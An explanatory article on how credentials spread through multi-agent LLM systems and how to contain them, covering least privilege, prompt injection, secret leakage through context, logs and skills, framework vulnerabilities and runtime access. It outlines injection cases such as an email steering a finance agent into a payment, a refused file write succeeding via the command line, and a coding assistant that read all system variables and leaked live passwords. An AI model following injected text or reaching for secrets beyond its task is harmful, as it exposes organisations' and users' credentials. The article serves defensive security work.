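# Secure architecture for multi-agent AI systems: how credentials spread and how to contain them

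## What is a multi-agent system made of, and where does it need credentials?

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Each agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and predicts what text should follow. The program sends the model instructions and material to work on. If the reply names an action, such as looking up an order or running a script, the program performs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the task ends.

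Most of those actions happen in other systems, such as a mailbox, a customer database, a payment service or a source code repository. Each of these requires a credential, meaning anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a token, a private key or an API key (a long secret string that a service issues to a program). Somebody has to decide which agent holds which credential. Much of the difficulty in securing these systems comes from giving every credential to every agent, which is the easiest choice.

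### One request, from the user to an outside service

A software company might run its support desk with four agents. One, the orchestrator, splits each task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A ticket reader works out what the customer wants, a billing agent handles charges and refunds, and an engineering agent looks into faults. A customer writes in about a double charge and an app that keeps crashing.

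*The Road to Agentic AI*, an overview by the security software vendor TrendAI, traces a request like this from the user to a planner, through memory and the model to the agents and their tools, and back. Nearly every step needs a credential.

1. The customer signs in to the support desk with a password, or through a login service that vouches for them. The desk now knows who is writing. It doesn't follow that the agents may do whatever the message asks, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn against treating proof of identity as permission for an action.
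2. The orchestrator sends the complaint to a model to get a plan. The model provider recognises its paying customer by an API key. Some organisations put a model gateway in between: a server of their own that forwards requests and holds the provider's keys. The orchestrator then authenticates to the gateway with a key from its own organisation, and the gateway authenticates to the provider. Every agent repeats this step each time it needs the model's next output.
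3. The orchestrator passes each agent its part of the plan as a message. Where the agents share one process or one machine, this step often involves no credential at all. The receiving agent acts on what arrives.
4. The ticket reader searches a vector database, a store that finds text by similarity of meaning, for past tickets that resemble this one. It authenticates with a database password or an API key. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, list such databases among the usual homes of an agent's long-term memory.
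5. The billing agent calls a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A local tool server may simply start as a child process of the agent and ask for nothing. A remote one can require an access token under OAuth, the standard by which the owner of an account lets a program in without handing over a password. According to Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, MCP's July 2026 authorization rules tie each such token to one particular server.
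6. The tool server presents an API key or an OAuth token to the payments company, which checks it and makes the refund. The payments company sees a valid caller. It usually sees nothing of the customer, the orchestrator or the message that set the refund in motion.
7. The result travels back as text, and the program puts it in front of the model. The model gets no reliable mark of who wrote which part of it.

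Authority is supposed to narrow as it passes down this path. Surapani and colleagues divide the path into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the system, the orchestrator, the other agents, and the tools and services at the end. They map information separately because text also comes back up. For example, an agent with permission to read an inbox can receive text from any stranger who writes to it.

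### What a credential lets its holder do

An API key or an ordinary OAuth token works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The program attaches the token to each request, normally in a header. A copy works from any machine that can reach the service until the token expires or someone cancels it. The specification's sample token lasts an hour. Static API keys often don't expire, and Surapani and colleagues describe their cancellation as manual and irregular.

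If copies are that useful, each credential should give access to as little as possible. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave this rule its standard form, the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also shortens investigations, they added, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

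Agents make the rule harder to follow because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps a task will take, so developers grant extra access to be safe. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses GitHub, the code-hosting service, as an example. An agent with a common type of broad access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can access, even if it only needs to read one file in one repository. Developers were granting too much access before agents, too. The same paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. It also cites a test of 11 LLM agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have worked.

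A program can also have access that nobody meant to give it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to doors without keys, which open by themselves for anyone who qualifies. In agent systems, this authority usually comes from the environment of the agent runtime (the process, container or machine where an agent's code and tools run). Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and, by default, passes on to every program it starts. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in these variables, unencrypted. A small script that the ticket reader runs to reformat a date can then also read the payments key.

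### Why text makes an agent hard to trust

Programs misused their credentials long before LLMs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a common compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so it could keep usage statistics there, but the same directory held the billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it.

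The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the customer did not. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from both its operators and its user, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy. Hardy proposed replacing file names with references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer could not have supplied such a reference for the billing file.

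An agent can make the same mistake without any attacker. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee without access to the personnel database who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it runs the query. The list of permitted accesses includes the pair (agent, database) but not (user, database), and the agent relied on the first pair when it should have checked the second.

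Hardy's compiler ran fixed code, so an engineer could in principle examine every place where it wrote a file. An agent's next action instead comes from the model's output, which depends on all the text the model is given, including text from strangers. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening model to approve it.

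The article's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. An LLM has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. David C therefore calls LLMs an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed the database attack. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model has direct access to the agent's tools. The article also cites a rule of thumb from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model handles text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

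Developers now train models to rank their instructions above whatever they find in a document. Surapani and colleagues accept that this training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions, but they won't rely on it alone because it doesn't rule those actions out. Tickets cost nothing to send, so an attacker can send many. If each malicious ticket has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, an attacker who sends a thousand gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

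What a successful injection can do depends on the program around the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems, whose developers have spent five decades learning how to run untrusted programs. It found true equivalents in agents for 11 of 116 standard operating-system mechanisms and no equivalent at all for 65, most of which are protections. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. Approval prompts and sandboxes can narrow that authority from outside, but the agent itself has no second, less trusted privilege level. Some tests on three widely used coding agents supported this. A file write that the file tool had refused succeeded through the command line, and sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. The experiments checked whether boundaries hold but did not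 measure how often attacks succeed.

Each agent added to a system is another deputy. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent but drops the "read only" condition. The payment goes out because the finance agent's tool has a valid credential, and every login involved is genuine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) places the weak point at the handover, where the receiving agent treats a request from upstream as already approved. The pattern is not specific to AI agents, as the paper notes, but LLM agents are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

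### The support desk: 20 pairs or 10

The support desk uses five secrets: one each for the model provider, the vector database, the customer records, the payments company and the source repository. This example assumes the desk has no model gateway, so each agent calls the model provider with the provider's own key. The work then requires the following.

| | Model provider | Vector database | Customer records | Payments | Source repository | Secrets needed |
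|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | yes | | | | | 1 |
| Ticket reader | yes | yes | yes | | | 3 |
| Billing agent | yes | | yes | yes | | 3 |
| Engineering agent | yes | yes | | | yes | 3 |
| Agents that need it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If all four agents run in one environment that contains all five secrets, every agent can reach every secret, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 agent-secret pairs. The agents need only 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10 of these pairs to do their work. The other half would help only an intruder. It includes access to the payments key and the repository key, which all four agents can reach although only one agent needs each.

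The gap widens as the system grows. Adding a sixth service that only one agent needs raises the number of pairs in the shared environment from 20 to 24, but the number needed rises only from 10 to 11.

Suppose an attacker takes over the ticket reader, the most likely target because its job is to read what strangers write. If the ticket reader can run code, the attacker can copy any secret within its reach, which in the shared environment means all five credentials. The attacker can then run up the company's model bill, read the vector database and the customer records, and send refunds wherever the payments company allows. With the repository key, the attacker can also copy the source code, or change it if the key permits writing. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component, and here the ticket reader's blast radius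 is the whole company desk.

With separate environments, the attacker gets three secrets and can't directly reach the money or the code. That's a large improvement, but the attacker still gets the customer records, because the ticket reader needs them to do its work. For the customers, that may be the worst loss of the five. Getting below ten pairs means taking secrets away from agents that do use them. A credential broker makes this possible. It is a trusted component that adds the credential after a request has left the agent.

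Dantuluri and Sundi measured the same contrast in a simulation with 8,100 possible actions and 2,000 random patterns of delegation. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when every agent carried one broad bearer token, but only 1.5 on average when each agent's token was limited to its own task. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, and the size of the gap follows from the set-up, since the broad token covers every action however many there are. The more useful result is that the average for narrow tokens depends on the task and does not grow with the environment.

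Separation is practical to build, at least on a small scale. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes a test environment modelled on a company's departments, where each of the 11 agents has its own token for each service and the servers reject calls without a valid one. Separate tokens also make it easier to trace what each agent did. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that if agents share a credential, it's impossible to tell from a service's logs which agent took the data. For the support desk, separation means issuing and renewing ten credentials instead of five.

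The count treats a key that can only read one repository the same as a key that can rewrite all of them. It also leaves out the messages between agents. For example, a hijacked agent that reads tickets can tell the orchestrator that a customer is owed a refund, and the orchestrator can then have the billing agent pay it, because the billing agent holds the payments key that the ticket agent lacks.

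## How does one secret end up in many places?

The support desk's ten agent-secret pairs assume that each credential stays where the company put it. But a credential is a string of text, and agents copy text constantly. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe the spread of a secret as a chain of five stages:

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters the system in a user's message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration.
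2. Propagation: the system copies the secret into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious reply from a tool or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the secret.
4. Execution: a service accepts the credential and does whatever its permissions allow, such as reading, deleting or publishing data.
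5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token keeps working outside the agent and the session.

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which sells a vault that keeps credentials away from agents, and their paper tests that vault. They therefore have an interest in concluding that secrets don't belong in prompts. They built the chain from earlier research and did not measure how often a secret travels its full length. The chain still helps to sort defences. Keeping secrets out of the model's context and the agent runtime prevents most of the copying, but it doesn't stop an agent from ordering a deletion it has permission to order, so they also want narrow permissions and a separate check on each action.

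### One key, pasted into a chat

Suppose an engineer at the software company asks the engineering agent why a nightly job keeps failing, and pastes the repository key into the chat so the agent can log in.

The program puts the message into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program typically sends the whole conversation again each time. If the investigation takes 30 more calls, the key goes to the model provider 30 more times. The application also saves the chat so the engineer can come back to it, and the developers' logging tool records prompts and tool calls for debugging. The agent may also save a summary for later sessions, often in a vector database.

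The agent then writes a script to test the job. It has just seen a key that works, so it may write the key directly into the code. If the script fails, the error message may contain the failed request, including the key. That message goes back to the model and perhaps to a monitoring service. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, a captured secret can also reappear in an agent's written reflections on its own work and be reused in later plans.

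Now the engineer notices the mistake and deletes the message.

| Copy | What usually happens to it after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | Goes, if the application really erases the record; backups may keep it |
| Model context | Later calls leave it out, unless another message or a summary repeats it |
| Model provider's records | Stay for as long as the provider keeps requests |
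| Logs | Stay until their retention period ends |
| Agent memory | Stays until someone deletes that entry, and later sessions can load it |
| Generated code | Stays in the file, and in the repository's history if the agent committed it |
| Error messages | Stay in any log or monitoring service that received them |

The details vary by product, and Kenney and colleagues did not verify deletion guarantees even for Corvic's vault. But the copies are in separate stores, and deleting a chat message normally changes only one of them. The reliable remedy is to cancel the key, which makes every copy useless at once. According to the survey, this often happens late, partly because nobody is sure who owns the secret.

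Copies in code are especially common. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners, counted about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024, according to Kenney and colleagues. A detected secret may no longer work, but they also cite academic research that found many secrets in public repositories remained valid long after the commit.

### Why printed output reaches the model

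A secret can enter a model's context without anyone pasting it there. Programs print normal results to one stream (standard output) and errors and diagnostics to another (standard error). When a developer runs a script by hand, both streams appear on the developer's screen, but when an agent runs it, the program around the model adds both to the model's context, including any secret they contain.

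Skills, which are installable packages of written instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, can expose secrets through their output. The Agent Skills guide for developers explains that an agent reads both standard output and standard error to decide what to do next, so it advises developers to write informative error messages. The advice is sensible, but because the agent reads this output, a forgotten debugging line that prints a token puts that token into the conversation.

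*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a working example in a Google Workspace skill. The skill printed the user's access token together with the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. An access token's short life offers little protection if the refresh token leaks with it. Anyone who could question the agent, directly or through a prompt injection, could ask for both tokens.

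### 17,022 skills from one marketplace

Chen and colleagues studied how common such leaks are on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, or 10% of the 170,226 in their snapshot from 12 February 2026.

They started with static analysis, examining files without running them. A keyword search excluded 8,343 skills that mentioned nothing resembling a credential. For the rest, they checked whether the written instructions told the agent to send or store a secret, and whether the code passed one to a function that prints, writes a file or contacts the network. This left 3,156 candidates.

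The researchers then ran each candidate skill in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They supplied mock credentials with a unique marker for each skill, so they could trace any leak to its source. They ran every skill three times on its advertised task and three times with malicious instructions planted in material the skill would read. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the attacked runs. Three of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,427 skills by hand. They judged 907 harmless, usually because the skill openly declared that it would send the credential to a service that needed it.

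The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. Carelessness explained 437 of the skills and 1,371 of the issues, which fall into four groups:

| Careless practice | Issues | Share of the 1,371 | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing secrets in debug logs and other output | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Writing secrets into code, documents or settings | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
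| Passing secrets in command arguments or web addresses | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in temporary files, caches or histories | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

The remaining 83 skills were malicious. One advertised weather forecasts, but its code secretly read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside server. More than a third of the malicious skills combined several techniques, typically disguised code followed by a means of remote control. SkillsMP removed all 83, but careless skills often do useful work, so somebody has to repair them. A reviewer who reads only the code will miss a lot, since the researchers found 76.3% of the 520 cases only by reading the instructions and the code together.

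In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of the 520 affected skills, 283 leaked credentials in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked in at most one and counted as affected because of what they did under attack. The paper's claim that 466 of the 520 (89.6%) were exploitable and leaked during normal execution is therefore too strong. "Exploitable" here means that a mock credential reached a place where an attacker could collect it. Nobody measured how many real accounts attackers had entered this way.

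Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of hard-coded credentials after the researchers reported them, but the removed credentials remained in more than 50 independent forks. A fork is a separate copy of a repository, and it keeps deleted material unless its owner merges the deletion. Malicious code spread in the same way, with one payload appearing in 330 files across 70 repositories under 15 different skill names.

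The paper also reports signs of AI-assisted development in the commit messages for about 72% of the hard-coded cases, and suggests that coding assistants spread insecure habits. That's plausible, but the paper gives no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded secrets, so the 72% may just reflect how often people now use AI to write skills.

The sample is large and random, so it represents SkillsMP well, and about 5,200 skills there probably had problems that this method would detect. The true number is likely higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could lose track of a secret copied into another variable. The study counted published skills equally, regardless of how many people installed them, so its results don't show what share of users were exposed.

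Other marketplaces may also differ. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners, examined 3,984 skills from the ClawHub and skills.sh marketplaces, and reported in a separate write-up that 7.1% expose credentials through the model's context or logs. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills on ClawHub, found that 49 (1.9%) were likely malicious, compared with 0.5% in the SkillsMP sample. The methods and definitions differ too much to rank the marketplaces. Still, skills on all of them should be able to leak credentials through printed output, because this kind of leak comes from the way agents run scripts.

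### Does dividing the work spread secrets further?

Splitting a task among agents could reduce exposure, because each agent needs only part of the information, but it also adds messages between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compares single-agent and multi-agent systems.

Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive fields, but the task requires only three. Any other field that appears anywhere, verbatim or paraphrased, counts as a leak. Half of the scenarios include an attack. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

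The final answer leaked private data in 43.2% of the single-agent runs but only 27.2% of the two-agent runs. Messages between the two agents leaked data in 68.8% of those runs. In 41.7% of the pairs, the two-agent system leaked data internally but gave a clean final answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the leak. Messages leaked more often than answers for all five models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 28.1% of messages and 3.3% of answers leaked, compared with 96.2% and 47.5% with Mistral Large.

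AgentLeak measures leaks of private data in general, such as diagnoses, salaries and social security numbers, rather than credentials specifically. About 82% of the leaks that the researchers sorted by type were paraphrases. A paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis, but a credential is useless unless it is copied exactly. The benchmark also counts data as leaked when it passes between two trusted agents, even if no outsider sees it. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe most of what they measure as unnecessary sharing that makes a later breach more likely.

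The absolute rates also need caution because the models are old and the teams had only two agents. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, without attacks, found leaks in 28% to 35% of messages. The paper attributes the gap to the attacks included in its main figure, but the attack-free scenarios in the main test still had a leak rate of 69.3%, so attacks don't explain it. In another attack-free set, chosen for tasks that invite disclosure, final answers leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). An output filter cut leaks in final answers to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. This result depends least on the choice of scenarios, because a filter on the final answer doesn't check internal messages.

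In a further sample of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools 62% to 86% of the time. Private data leaked into logs even more often, because logs record the model's working notes, including data that the agent decided not to pass on.

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) provides the closest evidence for credentials themselves. It tested a chain of four agents (a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor) in which every agent reads everything the earlier ones wrote. The agents worked on 2,000 tasks in a simulated company repository containing 40 secrets. With no defence, the final output contained at least one secret in 71.2% of tasks. The rate was 70.4% for the mildest requests and 73.5% for the most aggressive, so hostile prompting made little difference. Of 78 recorded messages between agents, 43.6% contained a secret.

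The paper's explanation is that if each of n later agents has an independent chance p of repeating a secret it can see, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 20%, the chance is 20% with one later agent and about 49% with three. The paper reports that leakage rose steadily as the chain grew from one agent to four, but it doesn't give the rates. The 71.2% figure shows that secrets spread easily through a shared transcript. But the tasks were synthetic and each targeted specific secrets, and the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), so the figure is a poor estimate of how often this happens in a real company.

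How far a secret spreads also depends on how the agents are connected. *Topology Matters* (2025) compared six ways of connecting four to six agents and measured how much private data an attacking agent could extract from another. Networks in which every agent talks to every other leaked the most, and chains and trees leaked the least. Leakage also rose when the attacker was closer to the target. A chain helps only if each agent passes on less than it received, which didn't happen in the *PRISM* set-up. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, this is difficult because the receiving agent can't tell which details the sender included on purpose and which the sender should have removed.

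Credentials turn up in real messages between agents. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that a configuration mistake had opened its database to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes 4,060 private conversations in that database, some of which contained correctly formatted OpenAI keys in plain text. Moltbook could not verify that an account belonged to an AI, so people may have written some of those messages. Either way, a mistake at one company exposed credentials for another company's service.

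At the support desk, separate environments are not enough to contain secrets if the agents share a transcript. If the engineering agent runs a script that prints the repository key, the other three agents can read it, and the number of agent-secret pairs rises from 10 to 13. If all five secrets reach the transcript, the number returns to 20, the same as with no separation.

The company could filter the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a filter that removed private fields the receiving agent didn't need. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A filter for credentials should reduce task completion less, since an agent rarely needs to read a key to do its work, but the filter first has to detect the key. When Tapwal and colleagues applied two common secret scanners to their agents' output, 64.2% of tasks still leaked with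 TruffleHog and 43.3% with detect-secrets. In a separate test, a small change to the key's spacing cut detect-secrets' detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%.

The paper's own method monitors the model's word-by-word probabilities for signs that it is reproducing a string, and stops the output before the string is complete. The paper reports no leaks with this method. It also reports that 89.3% of outputs passed through unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that 71.2% of undefended outputs contained secrets. The full version of the method needs access to the word-by-word probabilities, which closed commercial models may not provide.

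## What do orchestration frameworks and agent runtimes expose?

An agent can copy a secret into a message only if its software can read that secret somewhere. Often it can do so in an orchestration framework, which is ready-made software that connects models, tools and agents. LangChain is a library that programmers build into their own applications. Langflow, Flowise, Dify and n8n are servers with a visual editor, where users draw a workflow by connecting boxes called nodes. For example, one node might receive a form and pass it to another that uses a model to classify it.

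### Where frameworks keep credentials

A LangChain application typically reads its keys from environment variables. Developers often keep the values in a text file named .env, which the application loads when it starts, so each key exists both on disk and in the running program. Users of workflow builders expect to connect a mailbox or a database once and reuse the connection in every workflow, so the server saves these connections, including their credentials, in a database.

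n8n encrypts the saved credentials with a single key. The server has to decrypt a credential whenever a workflow uses it, so it needs constant access to the key, which according to GitGuardian comes from an environment variable or n8n's configuration file. In a default installation, the configuration file is on the same disk as the database. Encryption then protects a copy of the database on its own, but it doesn't help once an attacker can read both files.

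Some administrators also replace n8n's random key with one that is easy to guess. Older versions published an identifier derived from the key, so an attacker could test guesses against it without contacting the server again. GitGuardian found 31,793 n8n servers on the internet. Of these, 4,398 published the identifier, and 129 used weak keys that people had already leaked on GitHub.

Leaked API tokens for n8n itself were a more common way in. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, collected tokens from public GitHub commits and could reach 896 of the servers they belonged to. Of those servers, 321 (36%) accepted at least one token. The sample included only servers whose tokens had already leaked, so the 36% doesn't apply to all n8n servers. Many of the tokens appeared to belong to owners or administrators, who tend to set up the integrations.

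### From a code node to every saved connection

Workflow builders also let users write their own code for cases that ready-made nodes don't cover. *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, by Tokarev and Itach (2026) of the security vendor Cyera, describes what went wrong when n8n ran that code too close to its credential store.

n8n ran users' Python code in a restricted environment that blocked a short list of dangerous functions. Tokarev and Itach found two other ways to do what those functions did. Anyone whose account could edit workflows could therefore run commands with the server's own permissions. n8n normally shows ordinary users only their own credentials, but the server process can write to the database. An intruder could use it to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's and then use every credential the company had saved.

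A blocklist fails this way because the defender has to anticipate every route an attacker could use. Tokarev and Itach recommend running the code in a separate process that has no access to the secrets, which newer versions of n8n support.

If the support desk ran on a single server like this, all five of its secrets would be in one database. The company could give each agent only the connections it needs, but one escape from a code node would undo the separation. Model gateways such as LiteLLM concentrate keys similarly, and attackers have targeted them too.

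### Three flaws that opened these stores

Attackers don't always need an account. The table describes three flaws by their numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

| | LangChain: CVE-2025-68664 | n8n: CVE-2026-21858 | Langflow: CVE-2026-33017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of flaw | Unsafe deserialisation | File read caused by poor input checks | Code injection |
| Access needed | A way to get text in front of the model, in an application that uses an affected function | A reachable form of a particular kind; no account | Network access to the server; no account |
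| Secrets within reach | Environment variables | Files the server can read, including the credential database and its key | Environment variables and files the server can read |
| Fixed in | 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 | 1.121.0 | 1.9.0 |

**LangChain** can convert a program's objects to text for storage (serialisation) and rebuild them later (deserialisation). It marks its own objects with a reserved label. When it saved ordinary data that happened to contain this label, it failed to mark the data as ordinary, and so later rebuilt it as a LangChain object. One kind of object stood for a secret, and by default LangChain filled in its value from an environment variable.

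Cyata (2025), the security company that discovered the flaw, considers prompt injection the most likely route. Planted text leads the model to put a crafted structure in the metadata of its reply. LangChain saves the reply, for example in a log or message history, and rebuilds the structure when it later loads the reply. The attacker doesn't need to see the agent's answers, because one of the permitted objects contacts a network address when LangChain creates it and can send a secret with the request.

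Cyata, which sells security for AI agents, emphasises that LangChain was downloaded roughly 98 million times in a month. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of vulnerable applications because automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly. An application also had to use one of 12 affected patterns to be vulnerable. Cyata found no direct way to run arbitrary code.

LangChain's maintainers added the missing label check and also tightened two defaults, according to their advisory, which Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* reproduces. When LangChain loads saved data, it no longer reads secrets from the environment by default, and it rebuilds fewer kinds of object unless the developer allows more. The new defaults would have limited the damage even without the label check.

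A crafted form submission could make an **n8n** server treat one of its own files as an upload and return the contents. Techzine describes how the discoverers turned this into a takeover by reading the database and configuration file, using a key they found to forge an administrator's login cookie, and signing in. In some cases an attacker could also run code, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026).

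The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, but the score doesn't measure how many servers have a vulnerable form. According to n8n's *Security Advisory*, the flaw affects only active workflows that start with a form and end by returning a binary file. n8n first thought that only forms with a file upload field were vulnerable, then found that forms without one were too.

n8n released the fix on 18 November 2025 and published the flaw on 7 January 2026, 50 days later. It wanted to give customers time to update before attackers learned of the problem. The drawback is that administrators who postpone routine updates had no special reason to hurry during those 50 days.

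A **Langflow** server has an address where visitors can run the owner's public workflows without logging in. That address also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor and ran any Python code in it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on the company's decoy servers came about 20 hours after the advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. About five hours later, an intruder copied a server's environment variables, then searched for databases and .env files.

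Sysdig sells software that detects such intrusions, so it has an interest in showing that updates come too late, but the dates in this case support that claim. SC Media gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version, and CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates that release to 14 April, four weeks after the advisory. Sysdig advised administrators without a fixed version to block the vulnerable address or turn off public workflows.

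*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited before 2026 and 11 more by mid-August. All three work for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws. On one of their decoys, an intruder installed a program to collect credentials, but on another the intruder mined cryptocurrency, so attackers who break in aren't always after credentials.

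CrowdSec describes a flaw that let anyone read the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who copied the key before the software was updated could still forge logins afterward, so CrowdSec tells administrators to replace the key as well as update.

The most recent batch of flaws dates from October 2026. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a bulletin from IBM, which owns Langflow, on four flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Attackers can exploit two of them without an account, and another leaves stored credentials poorly protected. Only version 1.13.0 was safe, and nobody had reported attacks by early November. Version 1.12.8 also has an automatic login, on by default, that signs in every visitor as a superuser without a password. If this is left on, anyone who can reach the server over the internet can get superuser access without exploiting a flaw.

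### What an agent can reach because of where it runs

Fixing a flaw closes one way into the runtime but leaves its secrets available to the next intruder, or to the agent itself. This is the ambient authority described earlier. Security Arsenal, a vendor blog, lists what code inside a Langflow runtime could read, including environment files, cloud credentials in the home directory and tokens for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. These grant access in different ways, so removing one leaves the others in place.

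| Source | What it often provides | Why a child agent gets it too |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | API keys and database passwords | A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's variables |
| Home-directory files | Cloud credentials, SSH keys and saved logins | The child runs as the same operating-system user |
| Kubernetes token file | Access to the cluster's control system | Processes in the same container can usually read it |
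| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's cloud role | Programs on the machine can usually send the same request |

The metadata service is the least visible of these. Cloud providers run it at a fixed internal address, and a program on a virtual machine can get temporary credentials from it without a password because the request comes from that machine. A developer can delete every stored cloud key and still leave the agent with access to storage or databases. How much access depends on the role the company gave the machine.

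Home directories matter most for agents on people's own computers. In *Credential management for AI agents*, Sudbeck (2026) quotes a colleague at 1Password, a credential management vendor, about agents such as OpenClaw that can use a person's files, browser and terminal. Credential-stealing malware already searches the same places. A user who deliberately installs an agent that can run any command gives it at least as much reach as that malware.

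Child agents can easily inherit access that nobody chose to give them. Suppose the support desk's orchestrator starts the other three agents as child processes, and its environment contains all five secrets. By default each child receives all five, so there are again 20 agent-secret pairs. The developers can instead pass each child only the three secrets it needs. The orchestrator still has all five but needs only one for its own work, so the total is 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 pairs rather than 10.

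Getting down to 10 requires a separate launcher, an ordinary program that starts all four agents and reads no text from customers. The agents also need to run as separate operating-system users or in separate containers, because on Linux a process can often read the initial environment variables of another process that belongs to the same user. A child given only three variables might otherwise read the rest from another process.

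Outside agents can also reach some runtimes. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) reports a code-injection flaw in the endpoint where Langflow accepts requests from other agents. If the owner had enabled this feature and published an agent workflow that required no login, a remote caller could run code on the server, with access to everything in its runtime.

### Leaks without an attacker

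In a case reported in November 2026, a coding assistant leaked secrets during a routine code review. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *'I leaked secrets'* that the assistant could not find its configuration file, so it collected all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. Across 10 sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaks included production passwords and HR tokens.

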